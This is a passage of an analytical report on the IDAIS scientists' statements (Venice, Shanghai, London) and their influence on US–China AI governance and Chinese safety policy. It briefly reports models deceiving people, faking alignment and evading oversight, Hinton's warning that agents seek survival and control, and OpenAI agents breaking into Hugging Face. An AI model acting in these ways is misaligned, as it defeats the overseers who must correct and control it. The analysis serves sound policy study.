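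He argued that the proposals were practical and unlikely to strengthen China's military capabilities or reveal those of Western states, which made them suitable for two governments that distrust each other. He thought Britain was well placed to try them because it had created the first AI safety institute and had invited China to Bletchley, which Chinese leaders still praised. He also saw growing concern in Beijing, where the premier and the foreign minister had called for measures against loss of control. But he said Britain should screen technical exchanges in case they improved Chinese AI, and should not expect agreement on matters such as censorship.

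Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed the Venice statement, so the article is weak evidence that the proposals had spread beyond the participants' institutions. Britain and China held an official dialogue on AI, but no public evidence connects it to Singer's advice or to the statement.

AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, includes the full Venice statement and marks it as an editors' pick. The entry lists the statement as "enacted" on 8 September 2024 and as applying mainly to governments. "Enacted" here means only that IDAIS, which the database classes as a multinational initiative, adopted its own text, which has no legal force. The entry is evidence that the statement was cited, but no government is known to have enacted anything based on it.

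Ya-Qin Zhang went much further, saying in the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. The release is dated 15 September, the day before the Venice statement came out, so he must have meant the Ditchley and Beijing texts.

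If Zhang was right, some official document might be expected to name one of the statements. The only one found is the ITU's 2025 report, which cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements but not the Venice statement. No national government issued the report, and it appeared after Zhang spoke. Singer's account of Chinese policy does not support Zhang's claim either. Singer describes rising concern among party leaders and agreement among scientists, but does not attribute that concern to the scientists.

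Officials can use a text without citing it. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a former official, explained that Track II talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. This may be why influence is so hard to trace. It also means that a lack of citations cannot refute Zhang's claim, though the claim remains unproven.

### What governments did

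Ten governments took a step toward the first proposal that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement lists four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared guidance on interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

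The Venice signatories wanted authorities that could register models and respond to emergencies. The network's members describe themselves as technical organisations, and their mission statement mentions neither registration nor contingency plans. China was absent from the network and had no counterpart institute until CnAISDA in 2025. The network originated before the Venice statement, in a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The two are connected through Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, who signed the Venice statement, but the network's mission statement does not mention IDAIS.

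In 2026 the United States and China moved closer to reporting AI incidents to each other. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

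Bessent also said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he reported from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen nine days later was an agreement that a human should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The AsiaOne article does not mention the incident channel.

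A channel for incidents would do part of what the Venice signatories asked for, but only between two countries. The rest of the first proposal seems less likely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. That position is hard to reconcile with an international body that ensures states adopt safety measures.

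None of the sources found links these talks to the Venice statement, and their supporters cite other models. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, designs such a channel using lessons from nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and public health. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses a military agreement on maritime safety as its model. Oliver Guest, Elmgren's predecessor as head of the team, had written the 2023 guide to AI dialogues together with Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. The team therefore very probably knew of the Venice statement and did not need it to make the case.

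Recent events are a simpler explanation for the talks. Elmgren and Koh say the Trump administration changed its approach because of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that such incidents had made calls for common standards more urgent.

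### Objections about trust, verification and inclusion

Critics of the US–China talks doubt that China would cooperate in good faith, and their doubts apply equally to the first Venice proposal. Semafor found that even people who saw value in a channel for talks were wary of trusting China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Domino Theory reported the worry that Beijing would use the talks to extract concessions that helped it catch up. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted to combine any dialogue with tighter export controls.

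The record of earlier hotlines supports the doubters. Elmgren and Koh note that calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a mid-air collision near Hainan. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, so it would be useless in a fast-moving AI incident.

In Lim and Kok's report, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied that a notification system requires the two countries to recognise that they are both vulnerable, but not to trust each other first. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary, limit it to technical facts and use it routinely, so that officials have practice when a crisis comes. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that neither side should share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive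 data.

A modest channel looks feasible in these replies because it leaves out the commitments that the Venice signatories wanted. A voluntary system cannot ensure that states register their models, and it does not penalize states that stay silent. It also does not cover the companies that build AI systems. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that firms on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments arranged.

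The signatories acknowledge that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist, which is a problem for the second and third proposals. If they are right, no developer can now make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently powerful system, and its release would have to wait, as Russell has accepted. Verification between states also depends on methods that researchers have not yet invented. The signatories respond that trusted verification has allowed rival states to reach agreements before. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not show that the research will succeed in time.

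The remaining objection is about who signed. No Venice signatory has a listed affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only signatory from a leading Western developer. No critic is known to have raised this objection to the Venice statement, but a document from the same month shows what a different group emphasised.

On 26 September 2024, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration at the UN General Assembly in New York. Yoshua Bengio sponsored it with Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. According to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*, the signatories included people from Google, IBM and Alibaba. They called for scientific cooperation among "diverse and inclusive perspectives", stressed what AI could do for health and education, and applied the phrase "global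 public good" to AI itself. The Venice text does not discuss sharing the benefits of AI, though the Beijing text did.

Bengio evidently saw no conflict between the two documents, since he signed both within three weeks. The Manhattan Declaration was easier for companies to sign because it asked researchers for transparency and responsible conduct, while the Venice statement asked governments for audits and the power to block a release.

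Elmgren and Koh want their channel to include only the United States and China, because those two countries lead in frontier AI and a larger group would bring competing agendas. A small group works for a channel that binds nobody else. But the Venice signatories proposed standards for all states, with loss of market access as a possible penalty, and governments with no part in writing those standards would have reason to object.

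## The Shanghai statement of 2025 and the dispute over Chinese signatures

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ten months after Venice. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Andrew Yao is dean. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event with strong government backing, opened in the same city on 26 July. Chinese outlets called the scientists' statement the Shanghai Consensus and mostly mentioned it in passing while covering WAIC.

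### Deception in present-day systems

In Beijing the scientists had listed deception among the behaviours to rule out in advance. In Shanghai they wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Future systems, they warned, "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. (Concordia AI's Brian Tse signed the statement.)

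By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that some models deceived people to reach a goal, faked agreement with human values or evaded oversight. Singer, Elmgren and Guest noted these reports in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) and considered the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing.

The signatories made three demands, which IDAIS (2025) summarises:

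- Governments should require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after deployment.
- Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take. An international body would coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety is not something developers add later.

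The Shanghai statement's demand for safety assurances comes from the Venice statement, and its red lines come from the Beijing statement. The Shanghai red lines concern a system's actions, while several of the Beijing lines also ruled out capabilities. A ban on actions would be easier for regulators to check, but it would allow a system that could cross a line and had not yet done so.

Fifteen of the 32 signatories were based in China. Two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models, advises on policy and helps write standards. Nobody from CAICT had signed an earlier statement. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic also signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the dialogue but is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers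 are. Nobody from Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of AI signed this time, and no one has publicly connected their absence with the American export listings of early 2025.

### Press coverage in China and abroad

Geoffrey Hinton drew more attention than the statement he had signed. He gave a keynote at WAIC on 26 July, during what appears to have been his first visit to China. He told the audience that AI agents would want to survive and gain control to complete their tasks, and compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub as a pet. The Shanghai financial news service Yicai reported the speech in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), which mentions the statement only in its last sentence. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* has many of the same quotations and mentions the statement only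 near the end. Neither article lists the scientists' demands.

TMTPost did describe Hinton's own proposal for an international coalition of safety research institutions, which would work on making AI benevolent separately from making it more intelligent. The proposal was not one of the three demands, but readers of the article could easily have assumed it was.

Yicai gave the statement more prominence in an interview with Yao, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). But it called the statement the first global appeal to keep AI under human control, overlooking the three earlier IDAIS statements. It also said the scientists had written the statement during WAIC, which opened the day after their meeting ended.

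The most detailed press account was *WAIC 2025* (2025), which the trade outlet DataYuan posted on NetEase's self-publishing platform. DataYuan reported that developers would have to submit to third-party assessments, disclose risks and ensure that people could switch a model off at any time. It said the proposed international body would be permanent and responsible for "oversight", which is stronger than the coordination role described in the organisers' summary. The *Financial Times* had made a similar change to the Ditchley statement in 2023. All of these reports are in English, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese public learned.

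Hinton's meetings with officials are better documented than the statement's reception. On 24 July he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, together with Yao and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. Chen encouraged the visitors to pool their expertise through WAIC, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

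The scientists signed on 25 July, according to DataYuan, so Chen's meeting with Hinton the day before cannot count as an endorsement of the final text. IDAIS says participants presented the statement to senior officials and technology executives, whom it does not name. It does not say how the officials reacted, though it did after the Beijing meeting.

Web searches have found no Western news coverage of the Shanghai statement, although newspaper archives may contain some. By contrast, the *New York Times*, *Fortune* and Futurism all covered the 2024 Venice statement within days. In Shanghai the scientists had to compete with bigger news from the same city. The day after they signed, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and the conference released a 13-point plan for governing AI.

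### What Chinese signatures reveal about Chinese policy

Western specialists disagree about whether statements like these reflect a change in Chinese policy. Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that concern about extreme risks had spread from leading scientists towards the government. Singer and colleagues extended this argument in June 2025 by tracing how some of the same scientists had created a national body for AI safety. Soon after the Shanghai conference, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warned against this belief in convergence. He named Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as holding it, but did not mention IDAIS.

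Part of the disagreement comes from the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection against systems that escape human control, cyberattacks or chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear. The IDAIS statements are less ambiguous because they describe particular dangers, such as a system that deceives its designers. The ambiguity matters when readers have to decide whether an official document that uses the word reflects the scientists' concerns.

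The Carnegie argument starts from the claim that the Chinese scientists mean what they sign. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. He and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Yao told a Chinese audience at WAIC in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing. Neither the paper nor Yao's remark was part of a text negotiated with foreigners.

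Colville says that the scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, and he does not accuse them of insincerity. But he objects that the Communist Party's goal of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains what companies and scientists can do. Most of his evidence is about companies. A model must meet the internet regulator's standards before a company can legally launch it in China, and ten of the 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024 had also contributed to those standards. On scientists, he notes only that two contributors to the standards had also co-written a paper with Singer and Sheehan. People who help write censorship standards may also sincerely fear losing control of AI, but their work on the standards shows that a signatory's private views are a poor guide to what his institution will do.

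Carnegie also claims that scientists in China have influence with officials. Sheehan observes that academics usually fill government advisory bodies in China, while company executives dominate the debate in the United States. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, chaired a science ministry committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain "always under human control". President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained nearly the same words in October 2023. This is good evidence that a small group of advisers has influence, but the committee wrote the phrase two years before the dialogues began, so it is poor evidence for the influence of IDAIS.

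The sharpest disagreement is over what officials mean by safety. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan notes that this clause follows others on food and drug safety and biosecurity, in a passage on threats to the public, and that the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He infers that the party had large-scale dangers in mind. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology", but Singer and colleagues identify its author as a provincial official. The party's own commentary mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not explicitly the risks that worry the scientists.

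Colville looks instead at the rules companies must follow. The regulator's standards, issued in March 2025, require each developer to test its model with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's named some but also promoted official initiatives. He adds that some safety specialists consider the use of AI to manipulate public opinion on behalf of authoritarian governments a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, making a model meet the regulator's standards can increase catastrophic risk.

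Colville has the stronger evidence on present law, and Sheehan largely agrees with it. Sheehan had written that the safety evaluations in China's early AI regulations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' rights. But a government can censor chatbots and also fear losing control of more powerful systems. Colville shows that only the concern about chatbots had produced binding rules by 2025, which does not establish that the government had no fear of losing control.

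### The origins of CnAISDA

The main institution that Carnegie's researchers attribute to the scientists is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They name Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who have all signed IDAIS statements, as key figures. Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the launch.

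The English version of a document from the launch calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity, terms that the Beijing and Venice signatories had used. The Chinese version asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions praise the consensuses that scientists have reached, without naming any.

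The Carnegie paper quotes the Ditchley statement as one of several early signs of Chinese concern. It gives more weight to the institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley in November 2023, which gave Chinese experts a model and a reason to want a counterpart. In June 2024 Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference became more receptive to a Chinese institute after remarks by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who had signed the Ditchley statement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role. The dialogues helped bring CnAISDA's founders together with foreign colleagues, but nothing in this account suggests that the dialogues were necessary for its creation.

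Singer and colleagues also doubt that the new body changes much. At its launch it had no apparent staff or budget of its own and showed few signs that it would do domestic work such as testing models. They think the government probably supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Carnegie is not a neutral source either, because its president signed the Venice statement and Guest had previously worked with Fynn Heide.

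The paper suggested the July 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, and the results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the first of WAIC's main sessions devoted to safety. At that session, Huo Fupeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, confirmed that institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. He also praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law. But Concordia AI found little new on safety in the published summary of the premier's speech, and the conference's plan for governing AI did not say who would carry it out.

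Another speaker, Zheng Nanning, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. Zheng, an academic, has not signed any IDAIS statement, but he had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. His example showed that concern could reach the leadership by a route other than the statements.

### Framework 2.0 and Xi's speech of 2026

In September 2025 a standards committee and an emergency response centre, both under the internet regulator that Colville criticises, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It discusses catastrophic risks more fully than the 2024 version, including the risk that terrorists use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework also discusses loss of control and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

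The framework weakens the suspicion that Chinese officials discuss extreme risks only to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly for a domestic audience, since the regulator released it during a national cybersecurity week and the previous version had led to Chinese technical standards. But it is not binding, and they expect control of political content to remain the priority among the nearly thirty risks it covers. It also does not show that the dialogues had an effect, since the same standards committee had raised similar concerns before the Beijing meeting.

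Xi opened WAIC in person on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called the remark his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi also wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which the Politburo had endorsed in April 2025.

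Arcesati was unsure whether Xi meant the same thing by human control as safety researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's leading theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. The official summary, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), repeats that AI must stay under human control but omits the line about losing that control. Xi also spent much more of the speech on economic development and cooperation with poorer countries than on control.

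In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offered an explanation that does not depend on persuasion by scientists. Lu argued that leaders saw the dangers of Chinese models as distant when the models lagged behind, but that China needs to show it shares international concerns now that they are approaching the frontier. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Singer and Sheehan (2025) had likewise argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy swings between control and growth as the country's view of its technological and economic position changes. If they are right, official interest in safety could fade again.

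Supporters of an international agreement read the speech more confidently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, put the speech first in its list *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The list also includes CnAISDA and remarks by Yao and Xue Lan, but none of the IDAIS statements.

The framework and the speech support Carnegie's view that Chinese officials had begun to take extreme risks seriously. Colville's point about priorities also holds, because neither document binds developers. There is no sign in either that the IDAIS statements caused the change.

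### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, shifted its focus from AI that deceives its developers to people who misuse AI. In the text printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the signatories predicted that groups and individuals "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called for a legal compact requiring models above a certain level of cyber capability to be tested before release and, where necessary, released later. To slow biological misuse, they proposed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and research on removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. As at Ditchley,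 the two language versions differ. The English version gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. In July the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also described frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure, but by then Anthropic's Mythos had made that concern common among governments.
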